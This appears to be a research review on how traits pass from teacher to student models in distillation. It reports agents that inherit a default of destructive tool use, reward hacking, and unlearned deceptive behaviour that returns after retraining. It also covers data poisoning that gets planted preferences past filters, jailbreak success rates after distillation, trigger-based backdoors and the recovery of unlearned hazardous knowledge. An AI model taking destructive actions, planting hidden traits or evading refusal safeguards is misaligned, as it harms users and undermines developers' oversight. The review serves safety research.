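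In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama agent, a model that acts by calling tools, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe jobs, such as reading files and producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "delete", "wipe" and "clean", and the student trained on the rest.

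In the test, the student faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and could choose between destructive tools and harmless ones such as archiving. One of two control students learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

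| Model | Destructive choice first, in a written plan | Destructive choice first, with working tools | Runs that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that planning style explains part of the result for written plans. Every teacher had learned to write short plans that commit to one action immediately, and students that copied this style sometimes committed to a destructive action. When the tools worked and the agent could investigate first, the control students chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the original model. The student of the deleting teacher still chose one first 20 percentage points more often than the student of the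 reversible-action teacher, and this difference is the best estimate of the inherited trait's effect.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the same experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% for written plans. The researchers had another language model check the filtered data, and it removed only one of 1,200 plans. After retraining without that plan, the student with the 8.8% rate scored 27.8%. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied, so they mainly inherited a default for unclear cases.

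It isn't clear what carried the trait. The deleting teacher's surviving plans looked more cautious than those of the reversible-action teacher, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become safer. Filtering may have passed on information, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. This changed the mix of tasks in the training data, which a reviewer checking the remaining plans one by one would not notice. But heavy filtering can't be necessary, because with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters the filter kept most of the plans and the trait still passed. The plans are much closer in subject to the trait than number lists are, so ordinary clues in their content may have played a larger part than in the owl experiments.

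### From planted traits to natural ones

Planting a trait in the teacher lets researchers establish whether the student got it from the teacher, because they can train a control student on the output of a nearly identical teacher without the trait. Developers seldom have a version of the teacher that lacks only a trait that arose in ordinary training, such as a habit of flattering users. If the student flatters users too, both models may have learned the habit from similar data.

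Planted traits are also unusually strong and simple. Few models naturally have a tendency as intense as that of a teacher instructed to think about owls all the time. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues describe their traits as simplistic. Dubiński and colleagues would have liked to study hidden loyalties and the pursuit of reward regardless of the consequences, but these are difficult to produce and measure reliably, so they chose artificial skills and habits.

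Distillation may strengthen a tendency the student already has more easily than it creates a new one. One of the skills the researchers taught the teacher was predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which the student initially could not do at all. When the student trained on the teacher's unrelated text, it learned the right answer format but nothing useful about the network. It made real progress only when it trained on the teacher's token probabilities, and even then it explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with the teacher's 92%. Letter counting, which the student could already do badly, improved with ordinary text alone.

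The experiments could also underestimate the risk. Commercial training sets are larger and more varied than 10,000 lists of numbers, and they may contain text related to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues think this could strengthen transfer, although they did not test it. A negative result from a small training set is also hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned student seemed almost unaffected after 25,800 lists, but the same method transferred the preference strongly with 500,000.

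Askin and colleagues cite an earlier study that is closer to ordinary training. It examined reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks to get a higher score. Removing the cheating episodes from the data did not prevent the next model from becoming misaligned.

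## Planted traits when the base models differ

Planted traits can pass between models with different base models. Anthropic stated in its 2025 summary of the owl experiments that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* still treated this as a requirement in November 2026. If the requirement held strictly, a company that distilled a competitor's model would not have to worry about traits hidden in unrelated text. The effect across different base models is usually small when the student learns from lists of numbers. It can be large when the student learns from ordinary text, although researchers disagree about whether that text is free of the trait.

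### Taking "the same model" apart

Two copies of a base model share their architecture, their size, their pretraining text, the order of that text and the random weights they started from. Tang and colleagues varied these separately. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 160 million weights, some of which had learned from the same text in a different order. They found that the published variants meant to start from different random weights all started from the same ones, so they pretrained new models. They also used a set of OLMo models with about 1 billion weights to vary the pretraining text.

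The hard-label experiments repeated the owl design with number lists, except that the teacher got its preference from fine-tuning instead of a system prompt. Because none of these models had learned to act as an assistant, the researchers gave each one a prompt about preferences and measured the probability that the next token would be the animal's name. Each student had a matching control, trained with the same settings on lists from the teacher's base model, which had not been fine-tuned to have the preference.

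They repeated this with many combinations of training settings. An average over all the runs could hide an effect that appears only with some settings, so they counted exceedances, meaning students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. If the highest control gives "bear" a probability of 1.5%, a student at 1.6% is an exceedance. Some students will beat every control by luck. To find out how many, the researchers randomly shuffled the student and control labels 20,000 times and recounted the exceedances each time.

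The number of students that beat every control was higher in the real data than in any of the shuffles, whichever properties the teacher and student shared. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 774 students beat every control, while 95% of the shuffles gave 229 or fewer. So none of these properties is strictly necessary for transfer.

Planted traits transfer much more strongly when teacher and student share a base model. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students beat every control, and those students had a median gain of 35.3 percentage points over their own controls. With different initial weights and a different data order, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. With different architectures, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. These medians exclude students that didn't beat every control, so they overstate the gain from a typical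 run between different models.

Students that shared only one property with the teacher's base model showed only part of the effect. In Pythia, initial weights mattered more than data order. Students with the teacher's initial weights but a different data order beat every control in 47% of runs, with a median gain of 6.0 points, compared with 16% and 1.9 points for students with the same order but different initial weights. This pattern did not hold in OLMo, where students with the teacher's initial weights but different pretraining text did slightly worse (37% and 2.1 points) than students with the same text but different initial weights (48% and 3.4 points). Both OLMo groups did much worse than students built on the teacher's own base model (86% and 9.6 points).

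The theorem about shared starting weights suggests why, since it concerns the weights at the start of distillation, after pretraining. Two models that began pretraining with the same random weights but read the text in a different order have different weights by then, so the theorem does not apply to them.

A few runs between different models had much larger effects. The highest gain between Pythia models with different initial weights and data order was 61.1 points. But the strongest of these Pythia results often came after very long training, which also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text. The OLMo students had almost no such damage, so their gains of two or three points are a better guide to practical distillation.

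### Why number lists carry so little between models

Part of the signal in a teacher's lists can come from how often each number appears, regardless of order. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then rebuilt the lists by drawing every number at random according to those counts, which removed any pattern in the order. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the rebuilt lists still passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals. In OLMo they passed on 5% to 36%.

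As in the example of cats and 654, this works only if the student links the same numbers with the same animal. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, studied these links without a teacher. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on random numbers and estimated how each number affected its preference for elephants. When they left the 27% of numbers least favourable to elephants out of the training loss, the model named elephants in 80% of its answers, compared with 17% for the original model. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds and data orders. This preliminary finding fits the weak transfer between Pythia models that differ only in seed and data order.

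Blank and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in the models' activations. They made steering vectors for ten traits in Qwen2.5 7B and in OLMo 3 7B, then tested whether a model's own vector helped it predict what the other model had written under the same trait. Their measure was the relative reduction in prediction loss:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{L_{\text{unsteered}} - L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

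Each model's steering vectors reliably reduced the loss on that model's own text, but OLMo's vectors increased the loss on Qwen's number lists. This suggests that a preference would not pass between the two models through numbers. However, neither model was trained on the other's lists, so the test can't rule out a small effect.

Feng and colleagues had a Qwen2.5 7B teacher with a preference for cats write a million number lists, far more data than usual, and trained both a Qwen student and a Llama 3.1 8B student on them. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but found the same gap in repeated runs with 200,000 lists.

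Effects this small are easy to miss. A gain of 0.8 percentage points adds fewer than two correct answers in a test of 200 questions, which is well within chance variation. Tang and colleagues could detect it because they measured the probability directly and compared thousands of runs. Weak transfer may therefore have gone undetected in the original experiment, where preferences did not appear to pass from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5, and in the test by Dubiński and colleagues, where a Nemotron student did not appear to pick up letter counting from a Qwen teacher.

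### Good teachers and good students

A negative result may also reflect the choice of models. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during pretraining, and Tang and colleagues used 13 of these copies both as teachers and as students, in every combination. A simple formula described the results well:

$$\text{transfer from } i \text{ to } j \approx t_i \times s_j$$

Here $t_i$ measures how well copy $i$ passes on a preference, and $s_j$ measures how readily copy $j$ acquires one. With a correction for copies from nearby points in pretraining, the formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in thirteen such sets of comparisons, and for 90% to 97% on combinations the researchers had not used to fit it.

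Suppose model A has a teacher value of 0.9 and a student value of 0.2, while model B has 0.3 and 0.8. Training A on its own lists gives a transfer of 0.18, and training B on its own gives 0.24. Transfer from A to B is 0.72, while from B to A it is only 0.06. A developer who ran only the first two tests might wrongly conclude that neither model is very susceptible. In the real data, the copy of Pythia-160M saved after 85,000 training steps had an imbalance like model A's. Later copies acquired more of the preference from its lists than it did, and it learned little from any teacher.

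The strength of a teacher's preference doesn't determine how much of it the students acquire. After fine-tuning, early copies of Pythia almost always preferred the chosen animal, yet their lists had little effect. The text used to give the teacher its preference also affects how much is passed on. In a separate set of experiments, synthetic documents gave the teacher a preference for bears. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference. A developer who tests only the teacher's behaviour would miss this difference.

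### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Those experiments with synthetic documents used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for that text. Each student continued the first 64 tokens of documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and a filter removed any text that mentioned the animal. The control students learned from a placebo teacher, which was fine-tuned on documents that did not mention animals.

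Here the base model mattered much less. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, even when teacher and student differed in initial weights, data order or pretraining text, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. In a wider test, the preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built on its own base model. The direction of transfer still mattered, since Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

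The filter removed the animal's name from the text but not from the teacher's probabilities, so at each position the student still learned how likely the teacher was to write "bear" next. Bear-related tokens appeared among the fine-tuned teacher's ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's.

Tang and colleagues tested how much this mattered by training students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, with and without 43 tokens for animal names. Without those tokens, transfer within the same model fell sharply but didn't disappear, while almost none remained when Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M. So Pythia-410M acquired the preference mostly by imitating the probability its teacher gave the animal's name, much as the Shakespeare students copied their teacher's "tha". Filtering the text can't prevent this, but the method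 requires access to the teacher's probabilities and reasonably compatible tokens.

### Phantom transfer through ordinary text

Companies that distil each other's models usually train on written answers, and such text can carry planted preferences strongly from one model family to another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 3 12B to favour a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to keep its answers short, then had it answer the 52,000 everyday instructions in the Alpaca collection. They first removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, including "Parliament" and "sterling" for the United Kingdom. GPT-5.1-mini, given a full description of the attack, then rated each answer three times, and the researchers discarded an answer if any rating found even slight favourable sentiment.

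The remaining answers look harmless. One converts a temperature to "59°" and another defines an API as "A software intermediary". Yet students from other model families acquired the preferences. GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time when asked for its favourite in the relevant category, while students trained on short answers from a teacher without the instruction almost never did.

The researchers then tried to remove the preference from the data. In their strongest general defence, GPT-5.1-mini paraphrased every answer. The table gives the share of answers that named the target and, for comparison, the share when they instead removed a random tenth of the data.

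| Target | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets, though Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so the apparent increase for the United Kingdom may be due to chance. The exact wording seems to have carried much of the signal, but not all of it.

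The main objection is that the filters missed related meanings. Some of the evidence comes from the original experiment, in which GPT-5.1-mini rechecked the filtered data for the United Kingdom and removed a list of things people forget for a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The answer never mentions Britain, but "bin liners" is the British term for trash bags, and any model trained on enough English could have learned the connection.

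Feng and colleagues examined the data for Catholicism and found that about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". They gave a sample to another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with the original judging instructions. It rejected about half of the answers with such words, compared with 2% of the others. They then regenerated the data with Gemini as the filter. Students trained on it with the smallest adapter named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from only one training run and doesn't explain the remaining effect, which could come from fainter traces that Gemini also missed. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters* that they can identify the planted trait from the data without knowing it in advance.

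Draganov and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suggest that all language models learn shared associations between certain wording and certain people or places, so a student can respond to traces left by an unrelated teacher. Their results with open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, support this. Students named Catholicism more than half the time after training on answers to the 5,000 most open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time after training on answers to moderately open-ended ones. The disagreement is therefore less about the mechanism than about whether a better filter could stop it. Neither account easily explains another result from Draganov and colleagues, in which a steered teacher praised the target openly and its students usually acquired less of the preference.

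If the traces are meanings that all models share, traits should pass between model families much more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Both groups used Llama 3.1 8B as a student, which allows a rough comparison. It named cats in a few percent of its answers after training on a million number lists from Qwen, but named Reagan in 74% and Catholicism in 40% after training on 20,000 ordinary answers from Gemma. The second effect is many times larger with a fiftieth as many examples, though the teachers and traits also differ.

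Phantom transfer is still hard to predict for a particular student and target. When trained on the same two sets of 20,000 answers, Qwen3 14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. The proportion of training answers that come from the biased teacher also matters. With 40% from that teacher, a set of 5,000 answers worked about as well as a set of 10,000, so a developer can weaken the effect by mixing in enough clean text.

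Habits of reasoning can also cross between model families. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, started from a version of Qwen3.5 9B that had learned from other training to favour gambles and sometimes to invent justifications for breaking a rule against them. Students built on Gemma 4 12B and on a Llama-based model picked up the habit when trained on its written reasoning and answers. The teacher's reasoning is much more closely related to the trait than number lists are to cats, so the students may have imitated its style of argument. Removing every answer that breaks the rule may not prevent this, because the habit could also pass through answers to dilemmas in which the rules allowed either choice.

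## Refusal of harmful requests before and after distillation

Unlike a preference for owls, refusal is usually a trait the student already has. Most experiments start from chat models with some safety training, so distillation can strengthen their refusals, leave them unchanged or weaken them. Some experiments trained students on a teacher's refusals, some distilled on harmless tasks, and others weakened a teacher's refusals before using it to generate harmless training data. Students became less likely to refuse harmful requests in many of these experiments, including some meant to strengthen refusal.

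### Copying refusals on purpose

Models often refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages other than English, because most safety training is in English. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to fix this with distillation. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages, then fine-tuned three smaller chat models on its answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

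| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher, o1-mini, had a rate of 3.1%, lower than any student's before training, yet no student became safer after training on all the answers. Repeated runs gave similar results for Gemma and Qwen, while Llama's small increase was within the normal variation between runs. The rate also rose in larger models, by 6.8 percentage points in Gemma 3 12B and 8.4 in Llama 2 13B, though by less than one in Qwen3 14B. Full fine-tuning of Gemma 2 2B, instead of LoRA, raised its rate to 19.8%.

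The researchers partly blame borderline refusals. Another model classed 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as borderline cases, which are safe but close to harmful material. In a borderline case, o1-mini might discuss controversial history, or go along with a role-play while steering it away from anything dangerous. A student model that copies such answers learns to engage with sensitive requests but may lack the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe.

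When the students trained on simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before distillation. Gemma still became less safe, but by 7 points instead of 16.6. This version of the data was also more than 40% smaller, so some of the improvement could come from shorter training.

Removing the borderline answers didn't prevent a loss of maths ability. Llama's score on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all the answers and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals only. Zhang, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier. They think the same process erased some of the students' safety training.

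Better language skills can also make a model look less safe. Much of Qwen's apparent safety in Swahili came from its poor command of the language. Before distillation, 87% of its replies to harmful Swahili prompts were incoherent or irrelevant, and the judge did not count these as successful attacks. After distillation, about 10% fewer were incoherent, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

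Answers that include written reasoning give a student more to copy, including the teacher's hesitations. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, collected DeepSeek-R1's answers to harmful prompts and automatically filtered out the unsafe ones. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 of the remaining answers and 100 answers to harmless prompts. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned its reasoning from R1. The attack success rate against it fell from 60% to 20% on 50 harmful questions asked directly, but only from 66% to 54% when another model kept rewording the request.

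The researchers found five risky patterns in R1's reasoning:

- R1 doesn't notice that the request is harmful.
- It wavers over whether to meet the harmful request itself.
- It rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking details around it, such as whether to play a character. The researchers call this weak vacillation.
- It mentions harmful details while reasoning.
- It decides to refuse, then answers anyway.

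Weak vacillation did the most damage. Because it contains nothing harmful, it passed the filter, which removed many examples of the other patterns, and its share of the answers rose from 33% to 66%. In a smaller experiment with 250 training answers, removing the other four patterns did not help. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. A student that copies this hesitation apparently learns to comply with part of a harmful request, and may then comply with the rest.

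Removing every risky answer would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the researchers instead had R1 write new answers, with instructions to assess the risks first and refuse harmful requests immediately. Under the rewording attack, the average attack success rate of the four models was 13% after training on the new answers, compared with 63% after training on the original ones. The models also refused more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, about 7.5% on average, up from about 2%.

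Training examples with short reasoning worked about as well as those with long reasoning, but results were erratic when the examples contained no reasoning. When the researchers trained the same models on only a stock refusal, the average success rate of three kinds of attack fell from 60% to 1.3% on Qwen3 14B but stayed at 63.3% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Simple refusals had been the safer choice in the o1-mini experiment, so the best kind of training example seems to depend on the student model.

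In deliberative alignment, the teacher receives written safety rules with each prompt and reasons explicitly about which ones apply before answering. The student trains on the reasoning and the answer but doesn't see the rules, so it has to learn to recall them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this method with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer.

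The result depended heavily on the student model. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the attack success rate on DAN, a collection of prompts designed to get around refusals, ranged from 13.0% for Qwen2.5 14B to 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B. Qwen's rate fell from 40.0% to 13.0%, while Llama 3.2 1B's fell only from 21.0% to 18.5%. With a different teacher, the same Llama model's rate rose to 30.6%.

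The students' remaining unsafe answers seem to come from their training before distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each distilled student with the model it had started from, and found that the two models' token probabilities and internal states were more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. When the researchers drew eight answers per prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time. Choosing the answer whose internal state was least like the original model's cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests, relative to drawing a single answer. The students are in effect hybrids, since they have learned the teacher's way of reasoning about rules but sometimes return to their old behaviour.

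### Distilling on harmless tasks

Most developers distil to improve a student's skills and don't include refusals in the data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even without a teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues studied the effect of fine-tuning with a teacher in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). They distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers. Half of the training loss came from the answers in the dataset and half from the teacher's probabilities.

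The researchers also ran the models with and without a chat template, which puts special markers around the user's message and the model's reply. Without it, the models received the same content as plain text. All the main safety tests used the chat template, as a real product would.

Distillation with the chat template raised attack success rates the most. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with the template, but only to 19.2% after training on plain text. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Qwen's rate rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template, but only to 17.8% without it. Llama's HarmBench rate rose sharply in both cases, from 12.2% to 39.8% with the template and to 29.8% without it.

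To find out whether the teacher's format or the student's caused the damage, the researchers varied them separately for Llama and Gemma.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama on HarmBench | Gemma on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain text | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Plain text | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
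| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause and matters more than the teacher's outputs. Across the two models and both tests, attack success rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points when only the student used the chat template, and changed by −0.7 to +0.9 points when only the teacher did. These differences are small, and Gemma's large losses appeared only when both teacher and student used the template. Switching the Gemma student from plain text to chat barely changed attack success with a plain-text teacher (19.2% to 18.3%) but raised it from 16.9% to 51.4% with a chat teacher. This suggests that the combination of formats matters more than the student's template alone. Llama's result with plain text on both sides is also hard to explain if the chat template is the main cause.

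The teacher's probabilities weren't always necessary for the damage. The researchers also trained the same students on Dolly's answers alone, in chat format. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly higher than with a teacher. Llama's rate on HarmBench rose to only 22.5%, so the teacher's probabilities account for well over half of the increase Llama showed when trained with a teacher.

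Mixing chat-template and plain-text examples was a poor compromise. When half of Gemma's examples used the chat template, the student got about 90% of the usefulness that full chat training added over plain text, but also about 60% of the added attack success on SORRY-Bench.

Format may matter this much because safety training uses the chat template, so a model can learn to associate refusing with the markers around a conversation. Thousands of helpful replies inside the same markers could weaken that association. Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and compared its direction before and after distillation. The cosine similarity was 0.97 or more after plain-text training, but between 0.53 and 0.75 after chat training. In Gemma, chat training also halved the distance between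 the two kinds of prompt along this direction.

Training on plain text partly moved the loss of refusals from chat prompts to plain-text prompts. In plain-text tests, the Gemma student trained this way complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model. The chat-trained Gemma student did worse still, at 71.5%, but for Qwen the student trained on plain text did worse than the chat-trained one. A safety test in only one format would miss these differences. The study covers one harmless dataset and only LoRA training, so it's unclear how far the results extend to mathematics or programming data.

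### Teachers with weakened refusal

In these experiments the teacher was a normal, fairly safe model. A developer might also unknowingly distil from a teacher with weak refusals, and check only that the training data look harmless. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of this weakness a student would inherit. They weakened refusals in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B to five different degrees and had each version answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Then they fine-tuned fresh copies of the original models on the answers. They trained a control student on the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts.

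The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It leaves out the mildest weakening, which changed the teachers too little to give a meaningful ratio.

| Teacher's refusal | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| Slightly weakened | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
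| Moderately weakened | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Strongly weakened | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Most weakened | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The transfer ratios use the control student as the student's baseline. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is

$$\frac{60-6}{92-4} = \frac{54}{88} \approx 0.61$$

The Qwen student therefore acquired about three fifths of its teacher's loss of refusal from answers to harmless prompts.

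Qwen's students became less safe with each increase in how often their teacher answered harmful requests, but Llama's changed little until the teacher passed a threshold. A Llama teacher that answered 45% of harmful requests had almost no effect on its student. When the teacher answered 94%, the student answered 25%. Konig and colleagues suggest that the student's own safety training counteracts the signal in the teacher's answers, and that Llama's training was strong enough to outweigh the signal until it became very large. They didn't look inside the models to check this. If they are right, a developer who tests one student of a mildly compromised teacher could get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for a more compromised teacher or another family of models.

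The ratios are uncertain because the test had only 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the Qwen student's 60% runs from 49.7% to 69.4%, which alone would allow a ratio between about 0.50 and 0.72. Both models had 7 billion parameters, and a single automatic judge rated the answers. The most weakened Llama teacher also wrote broken text in 19% of its test answers, so the ratio of 0.25 from the next teacher is more reliable.

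The experiment also had no teacher that was altered just as much in a way unrelated to refusal, so it can't rule out that training on text from any altered model makes a student less safe. The students were copies of the original, unaltered model, and a student from another model family might inherit much less.

### Why refusal is fragile

Refusal depends on inputs that are rare or absent in most distillation data, and a model can lose it without any change on ordinary tests. Suppose a model begins each reply with either a refusal or an answer, and for a certain harmful request its score for refusing is 2 points higher than its score for answering. It then refuses 88% of the time. Training on thousands of helpful replies might lower the relative score for refusing by 3 points on every request, which would cut the refusal rate on the harmful one to 27%. For a harmless request where the score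 for refusing was already 6 points lower, the refusal rate would fall from about 0.2% to 0.01%, a change too small for a test of usefulness to detect.

A careful teacher can't correct this on harmless prompts, because it hardly ever refuses them either. Similarly, the student in the two-weight example stopped agreeing with the teacher on an input its training didn't cover.

Behaviour that appears only under specific conditions is hard to pass on for the same reason. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' text learned little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' output probabilities could learn much more. The teachers' broader abilities transferred even when students were trained on lists of numbers.

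Every training prompt in the o1-mini experiment was harmful, so the rarity of harmful prompts can't explain that failure. The student already had its own way of recognising harmful requests, and imitation may have disrupted it without providing an equally good replacement. Students with weak refusals have less to lose. Qwen2.5 14B, which initially complied with 40% of the DAN prompts, gained a great deal from its teacher's reasoning, while Gemma 2 2B started at 5% on its test and lost more than any other student in the o1-mini experiment. But Qwen3 8B started at nearly the same level as Gemma and lost much less, so the starting rate is only part of the explanation. The size of the change matters too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often lost more of their trustworthiness the further their probabilities had moved from those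 of the chat models they were based on.

Safety training after pretraining may also be shallow. It uses relatively little data and often changes the weights only modestly, so later training can easily overwrite it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could acquire sturdier refusals from SafeLM, the model that declined to write about Japan in a Shakespearean style. SafeLM's developers had built safety into its pretraining. The researchers used on-policy distillation with safety prompts to train the student, SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size.

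The researchers then gave this student and an undistilled copy of SmolLM2 the same conventional safety training, and fine-tuned both on school mathematics. Averaged over four tests, the attack success rate rose by 5.0 points in the distilled student and by 11.6 in the undistilled copy. The distilled student had acquired much of its teacher's resistance to later training, but it averaged 48.2% on tests of knowledge and reasoning, against SafeLM's 27.4%. The method also improved larger Llama models, even though they divide text into tokens differently from SafeLM.

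On-policy training may work better because it changes the student little where it already agrees with the teacher. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the loss of reasoning ability in safety training to imitating fixed answers. When the student trained on text it had written itself, safety improved and it kept more of its reasoning ability. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its on-policy students became safer and still answered harmless ones normally.

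## Suppressed knowledge and backdoors

A model that refuses to explain something usually still has the knowledge to do so, and anyone with the weights can try to recover that knowledge by retraining. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge itself. Developers train the model to do badly on a forget set, such as questions about dangerous biology, while keeping its performance on a retain set of other material. Afterwards the model may answer forbidden questions no better than one that was never trained on the subject, but its weights can still contain the knowledge.

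### Why suppressed knowledge returns

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a standard unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. The unlearned model got 26% right, about the same as guessing. After retraining on 60 samples from the forget set, it got 63% right. A version of the method designed to resist retraining held the score to 36%.

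Unlearned behaviours can return just as quickly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a model that had unlearned a deceptive behaviour showed it in 2 to 3% of tests after retraining on ten examples and in 88.3% after retraining on 25.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's score for a forbidden answer is $k \times g$, where $k$ is the strength of the stored knowledge and $g$ is how much the model uses it. Originally $k$ is 10 and $g$ is 1, so the score is 10. Unlearning might set $g$ to 0 and leave $k$ alone. A new model with $k$ and $g$ both at 0.1 scores 0.01, so the two would be hard to tell apart in a test. But gradient descent changes $g$ in proportion to $k$. With a target of 10 and a step size of 0.01, one training step returns the unlearned model's score to 10, while the new model's score rises only to 0.012.

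Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, looked for this difference in real networks. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. The second model was the ideal result of unlearning Korean, because it had never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two models' probabilities were almost identical.

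When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one recovered the language much faster. A student that started from random weights and learned to match the same probabilities was about as slow as the English-only model. They saw the same pattern in models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. As in the two-weight example, what remained depended on the starting weights.

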